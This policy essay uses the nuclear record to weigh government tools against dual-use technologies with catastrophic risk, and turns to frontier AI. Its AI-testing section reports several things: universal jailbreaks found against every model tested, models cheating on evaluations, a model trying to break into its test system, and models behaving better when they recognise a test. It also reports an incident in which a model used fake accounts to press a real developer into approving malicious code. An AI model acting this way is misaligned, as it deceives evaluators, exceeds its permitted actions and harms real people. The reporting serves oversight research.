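# How governments can act on an early-stage dual-use technology with catastrophic risks: policy tools and the nuclear record

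## The problem governments face, and the nuclear case in outline

Governments sometimes learn that a technology still in the laboratory could bring large benefits and could also kill on a vast scale. Officials in several capitals were in that position in early 1939. Two chemists in Berlin had just published evidence that the uranium atom could split and give off energy, and physicists soon saw that this might be used to run power stations, perhaps cheaply, or to make a bomb. Nobody could yet show that either would work, and officials had grounds for doubt. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, one of the founders of nuclear physics, had dismissed hopes of harnessing the atom as "moonshine", as Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history for the US Department of Energy.

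Scientists in the United States first approached the government in March 1939, when the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi met representatives of the US Navy. According to *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Fermi suggested that a reaction in uranium might run under control or might explode, and cautioned about the data then available. The Navy expressed interest and asked Fermi's colleagues to keep it informed, but Smyth writes in the full account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, that nothing else came of the meeting.

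That August, Einstein (1939) wrote in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* that physicists could almost certainly soon draw vast amounts of power from uranium. He thought a bomb was conceivable but "much less certain", and that it might prove too heavy for an aircraft. He also warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a committee, which first met in October and, by Smyth's account, received its first money, $6,000 for materials, in February 1940. Contrary to Einstein's expectation, the bomb came first, in 1945, and power stations for public grids followed about a decade later.

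Fission was a dual-use technology, meaning one whose knowledge, materials or equipment serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Official definitions vary, and Harris, Acton and Lin compare several in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. Under European and American export rules, an item is dual-use if it has both civil and military or strategic uses. A 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report on biology instead contrasts legitimate users with terrorists. The difference matters in practice because a customs officer can check a machine against a list but cannot tell from the machine what the buyer intends to do with it.

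A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more. One bomb of the kind Einstein described, which might destroy a port and some of the land around it, would probably have fallen short of that. The danger reached its full size later, with large arsenals and hydrogen bombs. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, rates hydrogen bombs at about a thousand times the power of the first atomic bombs. So even an official who took the 1939 warnings entirely seriously was considering a much smaller danger than the one that later developed.

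### Fission, and why the material was the hard part

The nucleus of a uranium atom contains 92 protons and a larger number of neutrons, which are particles without electric charge. When a neutron strikes certain uranium nuclei, they split into two lighter pieces and release energy, a process called fission. Each split also releases a few neutrons, which can split more nuclei and continue the process in a chain reaction.

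The outcome of a chain reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A single fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th round after it. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. If engineers hold *k* at 1, the reaction produces steady heat, which can drive a power station. If *k* stays well above 1 for long enough, the result is an explosion. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that a useful release of energy requires scaling up the reaction by more than twenty powers of ten. If *k* is 2, that takes 67 rounds.

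A bomb cannot use natural uranium directly, because more than 99 per cent of the metal is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the necessary chain reaction. Only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. These two isotopes, or variants of the same element, are chemically identical, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them. A plant has to use the slight difference in their mass, which comes from three neutrons. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012) describes one wartime method, gaseous diffusion, in which operators repeatedly push a uranium gas through a porous barrier. The lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily, so the share of uranium-235 gradually rises. This process, called enrichment, can produce fuel for many types of reactor or, if continued much further, material for a bomb.

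Plutonium offers a way to make a bomb without enriching uranium. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into neptunium, then into plutonium-239, which fissions even more readily than uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. The reactor can run on natural uranium if graphite or heavy water slows the neutrons down. Reactors that generate electricity also produce plutonium, which has been a problem for policymakers ever since. Uranium-235, plutonium-239 and similar materials that can sustain a chain reaction are called fissile material.

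In early 1940 Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that only about 5 kilograms of pure uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb, according to the American Institute of Physics' chronology *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*. Their secret paper for the British government, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), predicted a blast equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite. The first test device, five years later, used about 6 kilograms of plutonium and produced a blast some twenty times larger. But in 1940 laboratories could separate uranium-235 only in minute samples, and learning to produce kilograms took most of the money that the United States spent on the bomb.

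Ord's breakdown shows that about 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending went to two production sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the US Army enriched uranium, received 60 per cent, and Hanford in Washington State, where it made plutonium, received 20 per cent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 per cent. Ord puts the total at $1.83 billion up to August 1945, while Fehner and Gosling give $2.2 billion and a peak workforce of 130,000. The totals probably differ because the counts end at different dates.

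Money is an imperfect measure of difficulty, as Ord acknowledges. Science and design took only 8 per cent of the budget, yet no country could have found many more first-rate physicists at any price. Fissile material was also hard to produce partly because researchers lacked knowledge. German researchers mismeasured graphite, ruled it out, and had to depend on scarce heavy water from Norway; they never built a self-sustaining reactor. The American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on the centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning them. After the war, small groups made it work with fairly minor changes, and it proved about 50 times as efficient as the methods used at Oak Ridge. Fissile material was therefore the hard part in 1945, but some of the difficulty came from the methods of the time and went away as they improved.

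### The record from 1938 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explain the result |
| 1942 | The United States commits itself to a full-scale bomb programme, the Manhattan Project |
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| June 1946 | The United States proposes the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work; the Soviet Union rejects it |
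| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| December 1953 | President Dwight Eisenhower offers, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, to share peaceful nuclear technology |
| 1957 | Governments found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful nuclear technology and inspect it |
| 1968 | The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opens for signature; it enters into force in 1970 |
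| February 2026 | New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expires without a successor |
| May 2026 | A third NPT review conference in a row ends without an agreed outcome |

Building the bomb took much less time than agreeing on a treaty to limit its spread. Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb, and for about the first half of that time the American government gave the work little or no support. The main treaty on nonproliferation, which means keeping nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or groups, opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, when five states had already tested nuclear weapons.

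Nine states now have nuclear weapons. They held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. The total has fallen in most years since the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects the trend to reverse. The NPT still has 191 parties, but its latest review conference ended without an agreed text. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes that failure largely to disputes over Iran. The UN's disarmament chief stressed afterward that the parties' legal obligations still stand.

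Iran is also where inspection has broken down most visibly. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that Iran had kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where its highly enriched uranium is, some of which was close to weapons grade. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

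In 1945 American leaders feared a world in which every nation had its own bomb, but eight decades later only nine nations do. The dates alone cannot show how much of that restraint is due to the treaty and how much to cost, alliances and deterrence. One can still read the record as that of a failing regime, and Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that governments can rebuild the old treaty-based approach now that there are three leading nuclear powers instead of two.

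### Why the task falls to governments

The Future of Humanity Institute gives the standard argument for not leaving such risks to the market. Protection against a global catastrophe is a global public good because everyone benefits from it, including those who did nothing to provide it. Even a large country therefore captures only a small part of the value of its own efforts, and a firm captures less. Insurers and investors usually price a danger from past losses, but these risks have none. The costs of regulation fall on a few companies with a strong incentive to lobby against it, while the benefits are spread across many people and go unnoticed as long as the rules work. Many of the people with most at stake cannot vote because they are children or not yet born.

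The brief also tries to put a number on the neglect. It takes a world product of $70 trillion a year, assumes no growth, and discounts the future at 3 per cent, which makes all future output worth over $2,000 trillion today. It then assumes a 10 per cent chance of a technological catastrophe over the century, or about 0.1 per cent a year, and a loss of one tenth of that value if one comes:

0.001 × 0.1 × $2,000 trillion = $200 billion a year

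On these assumptions, the world should be willing to spend at least $200 billion on prevention. The arithmetic is sound, but the 10 per cent probability comes from a poll of participants at a 2008 conference on global risks, and the result is proportional to it. A probability of 1 per cent would give $20 billion, which is still a large sum.

A more awkward objection is that governments won't necessarily do this work well just because markets fail to do it. Elections also encourage short-term thinking, and one government acting alone faces much the same problem as one firm, since others can benefit from the safety without contributing to it or can carry on with the dangerous work. In the nuclear case, governments rather than markets created the danger. According to Ord, all five major powers of the Second World War attempted the bomb, and the one that succeeded did so with public money. Governments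 have often been the source of these risks, but they have to handle them because nobody else has the authority to.

### Technologies that pose the question now

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is the closest current parallel. Private companies lead much of its development, and armed forces in nuclear-armed states are adopting AI. Perry World House notes that governments readily disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons on its own but have made no formal commitment against it. Negotiators at the May 2026 NPT conference included a reference to human control over nuclear weapons in their first draft but dropped it from the last one.

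Engineered biology, the design and alteration of living things, could yield medicines, but also pathogens worse than natural ones. Many people already have the tools for it. Harris and colleagues write that companies and even individuals could use it to do harm. They also point out that a victim may be unable to tell who released a disease, which weakens any threat of retaliation.

The newest case is cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, medical records and military messages secret. AI systems now find weaknesses in it. The same finding can help a defender repair a system or an attacker read what it protected. The path from such a weakness to millions of deaths is less direct than with a pathogen or a bomb, but researchers face much the same choice about what to publish as physicists did in 1939.

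All of these differ from the atomic bomb, which governments built in secret during a world war. Ord recommends reading the bomb's history as the record of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warns against using it as a map. Nuclear history is still the fullest record available, because governments have tried nearly every policy tool on the technology and the results span decades.

Governments face these decisions in a rough order. A government must find out early what the technology could do, and judge whether it depends on a scarce input that outsiders can control, as nuclear weapons depend on fissile material. It must choose when to act, knowing that a technology is easiest to steer while its effects are still unclear (the Collingridge dilemma). It decides whether to develop the technology, who should do so and in what form. It then decides how to limit what scientists publish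 and share, how to control materials, equipment and finished systems, and what legal duties to place on developers at home. Finally, it needs a way to monitor compliance, bring other states into the agreement and enforce the terms. In practice, governments take these steps out of order. American scientists were already holding back papers on fission in 1940, two years before their government decided to build a bomb.

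## Finding out early what the technology could do

By the summer of 1940, the British and American governments each had a committee of scientists studying the military uses of uranium. In July 1941 the British committee, code-named MAUD, reported that a bomb was practicable. It told ministers how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, what the plant would cost and when the first bomb could be ready. The American committee, under Lyman Briggs, had started about six months earlier but had mostly studied whether uranium could produce power.

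### The MAUD and Briggs committees

The British inquiry grew out of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. Frisch and Peierls were enemy aliens with little access to officials, so they gave the memorandum to their head of department, Mark Oliphant, according to *Crucial?*, a history of Britain's part in the bomb (Lee, 2022). Oliphant sent it to Henry Tizard, who chaired a government committee on air defence, and through Tizard it reached G. P. Thomson, a physicist already leading an official inquiry into chain reactions. A politician with some interest in science could follow even the technical half of the memorandum. Lee calls the material Roosevelt had seen six months earlier "rather indigestible" by comparison.

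Tizard told the War Cabinet that the work was very unlikely to produce anything of military importance, and the MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief". The committee ran experiments on separating the isotopes and asked manufacturers how long a plant would take to build. Imperial Chemical Industries thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, since a piece of uranium-235 below the critical size does not explode. But it also told ministers that they could proceed in steps, putting off the largest spending until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the plant.

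Briggs directed the National Bureau of Standards, the American government's measurement laboratory. At first his committee had only two other official members, an Army officer and a Navy officer, and physicists attended as guests. At a meeting in April 1940, Smyth writes, the general feeling was that the work should go faster, but the group made no definite recommendations because it was waiting for a measurement on carbon. More scientists joined in June, when Roosevelt placed the committee under a new defence research body, but Fermi and the refugees who had pressed for the work did not become members. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory had several million.

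The American programme also missed the crucial idea of using fast neutrons for two years, until British scientists pointed it out. The Americans had been thinking about slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more readily. Ord explains that in a bomb, a slow-neutron reaction would heat the uranium and push it apart before much of it had split. Fast neutrons avoid this problem.

When the MAUD report drew no reply, Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941, officially to discuss radar. He found that Briggs had been keeping the reports in his safe and had not shown them to the committee, according to the Nuclear Museum. Oliphant then briefed Ernest Lawrence, a prominent physicist at Berkeley, who took the case to Washington.

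The MAUD report also reached the American government by another route. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had received a draft in July through the London liaison office, according to OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a history page from the US Department of Energy. It impressed him because it contained a plan for producing a bomb, drawn up by scientists he and Roosevelt respected.

Briggs also deserves credit for asking for an outside review in the spring of 1941. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, appointed a panel under the physicist Arthur Compton to judge the military importance of uranium in general. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee*, the panel's first, listed radioactive material for use as a weapon first among the military applications. A second report, with engineers added to the panel, disappointed Bush. For the third, he told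 Compton to work out the critical mass and destructive power of a bomb. That report, National Academy of Sciences (1941), examined the chance of success with uranium-235 and the damage to expect. It was issued in November 1941 and supported a larger effort. The panel had not seen the British report, so Bush had two independent assessments, and the American one was more cautious. In December the government decided to enlarge the programme.

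The MAUD committee had a narrower question than its American counterpart, working nuclear physicists as members, and a short path to ministers. The Americans did better once Bush gave them much the same things. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Britain was already at war and the United States was not. Bush and his deputy, James Conant, also knew how hard enrichment would be, and doubted that it was worth the scientists it would take from other war work. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a history of the Manhattan Project, therefore rejects the idea that American leaders simply failed to understand the science.

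### How good the estimates were

Early estimates of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, ranged from tons to pounds. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published a figure of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding shell to reflect neutrons back. Less than a year later, Frisch and Peierls first estimated "a pound or two". The cost of a bomb depends on this mass multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram. The separation cost was equally uncertain, so errors in the two estimates could compound.

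By July 1941 the range had narrowed greatly. The table compares the MAUD committee's main estimates with the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, using Ord's figures for the outcome and the predicted running cost.

| | MAUD estimate, July 1941 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in each bomb | 25 lb (11 kg) | about 51 kg | 5 times too low |
| Blast, in tons of TNT | 1,800 | about 13,000 | 7 times too low |
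| Cost of the plant | £5 million ($20 million) | at least $870 million | over 40 times too low |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million | 70 times too low |
| First bomb | material ready by end of 1943 | August 1945 | over a year and a half late |

The physical estimates were more accurate than the first two rows suggest. The designers of the Hiroshima bomb used more than twice the uranium they needed, and the predicted blast per kilogram was within a factor of two of the actual figure. Ord puts the predicted blast at 3,600 tons and considers the estimate close enough for practical planning.

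The MAUD committee's industrial estimates were poor, even though the output it planned for was close to what American plants later achieved. It planned for 1 kilogram of uranium-235 a day, and at the end of the war the American plants were producing about 0.85 kilograms, enough for one bomb every two months. The committee's members could check much of the physics in a laboratory, but nobody had ever built a plant like this. They also dismissed plutonium and three of the four leading enrichment methods, while the Americans ended up using plutonium and two of those three methods. Ord estimates that the uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs.

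The MAUD report's low cost estimate may even have helped its reception. Wellerstein notes that German scientists predicted the amount of uranium needed for a bomb more accurately than Frisch and Peierls did, and Germany decided against building one. The MAUD estimates were good enough to show that one aircraft could carry a weapon able to wreck a city, which was what ministers most needed to know in 1941, but they were a bad basis for a budget. An official with a similar report today should probably trust the scientists' account of what the technology could do much more than their cost estimates.

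### The mistaken race with Germany

Governments can also fear a threat that doesn't exist. Fear of a German bomb had driven the refugee physicists from the beginning. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) dates the peak of this fear among American scientists to mid-1942. That June, Compton, by then head of the Chicago laboratory working on the bomb, warned Bush that Germany might be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence from Germany, but assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew and might have started sooner.

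Compton was right about what the Germans knew. But German Army Ordnance had reviewed the prospects for a bomb early in 1942 and turned down a full programme. Its officials thought a bomb was feasible but too costly, risky and slow, and they expected to win the war soon without one. Compton's fear seems to have been genuine, but he was no longer independent, as he had been when he led the 1941 reviews. Wellerstein points out that the fear also suited him, because he wanted his own project to go faster.

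Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies barely spied on Germany's nuclear programme while going to great lengths to sabotage its supply of heavy water. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, appointed a dedicated intelligence group only in late 1943. By the end of that year, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. Its officers could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and they saw no sign of construction on an industrial scale. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not treat that conclusion as final while there were still grounds for doubt.

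Stronger evidence came in November 1944, when an American team following the advancing troops seized German papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific head, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, in a passage quoted in the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. He was less sure at the time, and according to Wellerstein, Groves was not fully convinced until spring 1945, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials.

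Groves set a standard of proof that little short of Germany's defeat could meet, so the intelligence could not affect his decisions. He had reason to be cautious, since failing to see a secret programme does not prove that there is none. But even rough information would have been more useful in mid-1942, before the United States committed to building the bomb, than near-certainty was in 1945.

After overestimating Germany's progress toward a bomb, American intelligence underestimated the Soviet Union's. It expected the first Soviet bomb around 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Houghton, who has compared the intelligence efforts against the two countries, judges that the one against the Soviet Union failed in collection, analysis and dissemination.

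### Tools for finding out

The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief lists several ways for a government to learn about such risks before they arrive. The first is to pay scientists to report on dangers from their own field. The brief recommends that they specify exactly which circumstances would lead to a bad outcome and show how far their conclusions change when their assumptions do. The MAUD report did some of this, but it was about how to make the weapon and win the war with it. In the United States, Bush told the atomic scientists to leave policy alone. Ord considers that a large mistake, because scientists did much of the most perceptive thinking about nuclear policy at the time. He suggests that officials could have commissioned written advice while making clear they had no duty to follow it.

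Horizon scanning means regularly searching sources such as scientific journals for early signs of important developments. In April 1939, a French team published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and within a week German officials had held a secret meeting on the subject. But important results can be overlooked even when they are published. In 1940, Soviet physicists published correct results on graphite in a leading American journal, which could have saved the German reactor programme from relying on its own faulty measurement. Ord finds no sign that the Germans noticed. A scanning team therefore needs people who know which open questions matter.

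Officials can add what the scanners find to a risk register, a list they use to compare dangers and assign responsibility for them. The Oxford brief recommends including unprecedented technological risks "with appropriate timelines". A register that covers only the next few years will omit a technology that may take twenty years to mature, and if officials rely on past frequencies, they will also leave out anything that has never happened.

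If a danger looks serious, the government can commission an independent review. The brief's model is the Stern Review, which examined the economics of climate change for the British government. The Academy's reports of 1941 suggest that governments should word the question as carefully as they choose the reviewers. Bush got a list of applications when he asked about "military importance", and he got a report he could take to the president only after asking about critical mass and destructive power.

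Researchers may also have concerns that officials have not thought to ask about. The brief proposes a government contact point where scientists and engineers could report safety concerns anonymously. It would resemble an anti-terrorism hotline but would also cover accidents and side effects, and its staff would need enough expertise to judge a report and act on it quickly. Oliphant had no such channel, so he crossed an ocean to get round a committee chairman, which most researchers would not do. When he passed British findings to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Lee writes, he specified that he did so "as an individual and without any official status".

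Early warnings help little if governments don't act on them. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology, including officials from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Most doubted that existing arrangements were adequate, and several thought governments would improve them only after a disaster. A UN official responsible for health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The sample is small, and the researchers found people partly through their own contacts, so the interviews show how some insiders see the problem but not how common that view is.

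### Testing AI systems

With AI, a government can also test the technology itself. Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years of testing, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its tests cover cyberattacks, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and influence over people, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The United States set up a similar body within its standards agency and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

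AISI's staff also try to break the safeguards meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

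Tests like these are good at showing that a model can do something, such as complete a cyberattack in the laboratory. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. Models also cheat, and AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the detection software may miss some cases. In one cyber test that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the testing system itself.

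A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, looks for it in the model's internal workings as well as its written output. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice the model made, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company did not report how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction.

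Another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), tried to measure directly how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reports results from a task that invited cheating, run with and without an opening line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one task, chosen because it had seemed the most telling, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, a government testing a model could record good behaviour that appears mainly when the model has been told it is under test.

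Testing can also do harm. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, which was then their normal practice, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests.

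XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later tests, but that the institute and the company disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test. AISI's researchers recreated the incident in simulation to find out what had gone wrong. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

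That advice gives officials a workable rule for late 2026. They should worry if a model behaves badly in a test, but be only slightly reassured if it behaves well, and less so as models get better at recognising tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests before release indicate a weakening in several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

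### How much prevention is worth

Whether any of this deserves serious money depends on how large the risk is. In general form, the Oxford brief's calculation of what prevention is worth is:

annual value = *p* × *L* × *Y* ÷ *r*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *L* is the share of all future output it would destroy, *Y* is the world's yearly output, and *r* is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. Dividing *Y* by *r* gives the present value of all future output if the economy never grows. With the brief's inputs, the result is $233 billion, which the brief rounds down to $200 billion. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects the result.

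| Assumption changed | Value per year |
|---|---|
| None (10 per cent chance over a century, one tenth lost, 3 per cent discount rate, no growth) | $233 billion |
| Discount rate of 5 per cent | $140 billion |
| Economic growth of 2 per cent a year | about $700 billion |
| Half of future output lost | about $1,170 billion |
| 1 per cent chance over a century | $23 billion |

The brief leaves out growth, the value of avoiding a gamble on this scale, and every loss that has no price, all of which make its figure too low. But its probability estimate could easily make the figure too high, because it comes from a poll at a conference on global risks, where people probably worry about those risks more than most experts do. After a year of experiments, the MAUD committee still misjudged the cost of a plant by a factor of more than 40, so a tenfold error in a number from a poll would not be surprising.

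The formula also gives the value of removing the whole risk, which no government programme could do. A programme that removed one hundredth of the risk would be worth about $2 billion a year under the brief's assumptions, or about $200 million a year if the true chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent.

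## Judging whether the technology can be controlled as nuclear technology was

Officials who take a new danger seriously often reach for institutions they already know. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the UN Secretary-General proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the American agency that regulates nuclear plants, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) recount in *AI and the A-bomb*. The nuclear institutions worked, so far as they did, because of particular facts about uranium, reactors and the states that built them. An official can check whether similar facts hold for a new technology by asking six questions:

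1. Does the technology depend on a scarce physical input?
2. Can outsiders see the work?
3. Can an observer tell peaceful from harmful use?
4. How widely do armed forces and the civilian economy use it?
5. Do states or firms develop it?
6. Do the main powers agree on the danger?

### Scarce inputs and visible work

A government that controls a scarce input to a technology doesn't also have to control knowledge of how the technology works. For nuclear weapons, that input is fissile material. In 2016 Harris and colleagues counted 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and fewer than ten that supplied reactors or enrichment or separation technology. An agreement among so few suppliers can cover most of the trade.

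Biology has no such short list of items to control. The Australia Group, whose member states coordinate their export rules, controls more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment, and new techniques keep adding to the possible threats. For cyber weapons there is almost nothing to list, because anyone with a computer can in principle write one. Without a few essential items to control, a government has to rely more on rules for people and laboratories, which are harder to enforce because so many people and laboratories have to follow them.

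Scarcity can also fade, as it did when the centrifuge made enrichment far more efficient. A lack of skill is sometimes the remaining obstacle. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* gives the example of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco. The plans were incomplete and lacked the designers' unwritten knowledge of why they had chosen certain materials and dimensions. By one estimate, Pakistan needed six years to finish its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler machines on their own took two years on average. The missing knowledge delayed Pakistan's bomb but did not prevent it. Missing knowledge would probably cause less delay with a copied AI model, because the copy already works.

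How visible a technology is determines whether a government can monitor it with its own intelligence or has to negotiate for inspections. Nuclear material leaves detectable traces, but work on the other parts of a bomb has no obvious signature. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* cites an American official who wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often locate a nuclear plant but usually could not tell what went on inside it. Inspectors therefore had to enter the plants to find out.

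AI development may be harder to detect than nuclear work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments can't rely on detecting a secret data centre and recommends tracking chips instead. A biology laboratory can be small and look like any other, and a mathematician looking for a flaw in a cipher does nothing that outsiders could observe.

### Distinguishability and integration

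Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why states limit some dual-use technologies and not others. An arms agreement has to give each side enough information to catch cheating but not so much that inspectors learn other secrets. Two properties of a technology affect how hard it is to strike that balance.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development or deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. The harder they are to tell apart, the more closely inspectors have to look.

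Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and how cheaply they can put it to further uses. It raises the price of letting inspectors in. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check a limit on armed drones could also learn how a country would build other military drones in wartime, and might take home trade secrets about their power systems. Combining the two properties gives four situations:

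| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Agreement is easiest (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement needs intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | Agreement is possible with little or no inspection (warships, aircraft) | A "dead zone" where agreement is least likely (cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

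Peaceful and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart, because an enrichment plant can serve either. American intelligence judged in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium programme were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". States accepted inspectors anyway, because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider security objection. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

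Klyman and Piliero argue instead that a hard line separates peaceful from military nuclear work, since a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium. Each description is accurate for some countries. Outsiders can fairly easily judge whether a country's nuclear work is peaceful if it buys its reactor fuel abroad and has no enrichment plant, but not if it enriches its own uranium, as Iran does. Governments created part of that separation through supply agreements in which a customer receives fuel and promises not to enrich uranium.

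The distinguishability of military and civilian uses can therefore change, sometimes without anyone intending it. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans demanded inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

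Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed category over time. They found strong support in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, neutral results in five and no contrary case. The fit is impressive, but they judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, though probably few governments ever wanted a treaty limiting them. The dead zone contains only five episodes, and one of them, biology since 1953, did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. They still count this episode as fitting the theory because the treaty has no means of verification. The two properties are a good guide to what kind of inspection states will accept, but they are less reliable for predicting whether states will agree at all.

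### Who develops it, and whether rivals agree

Treaties bind states, so when states also run the laboratories, as they did in the early nuclear decades, the parties to a treaty control the work directly. Private utilities now operate some power stations, but governments generally settle those companies' interests at home before negotiating abroad.

When firms lead the development of a technology, a government first has to regulate its own firms. In 2023 firms built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, by Klyman and Piliero's count. Firms also influence treaties. During negotiations over the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. However, a government can regulate a domestic firm far more easily than a foreign weapons programme, because the firm has a known location and a business to lose.

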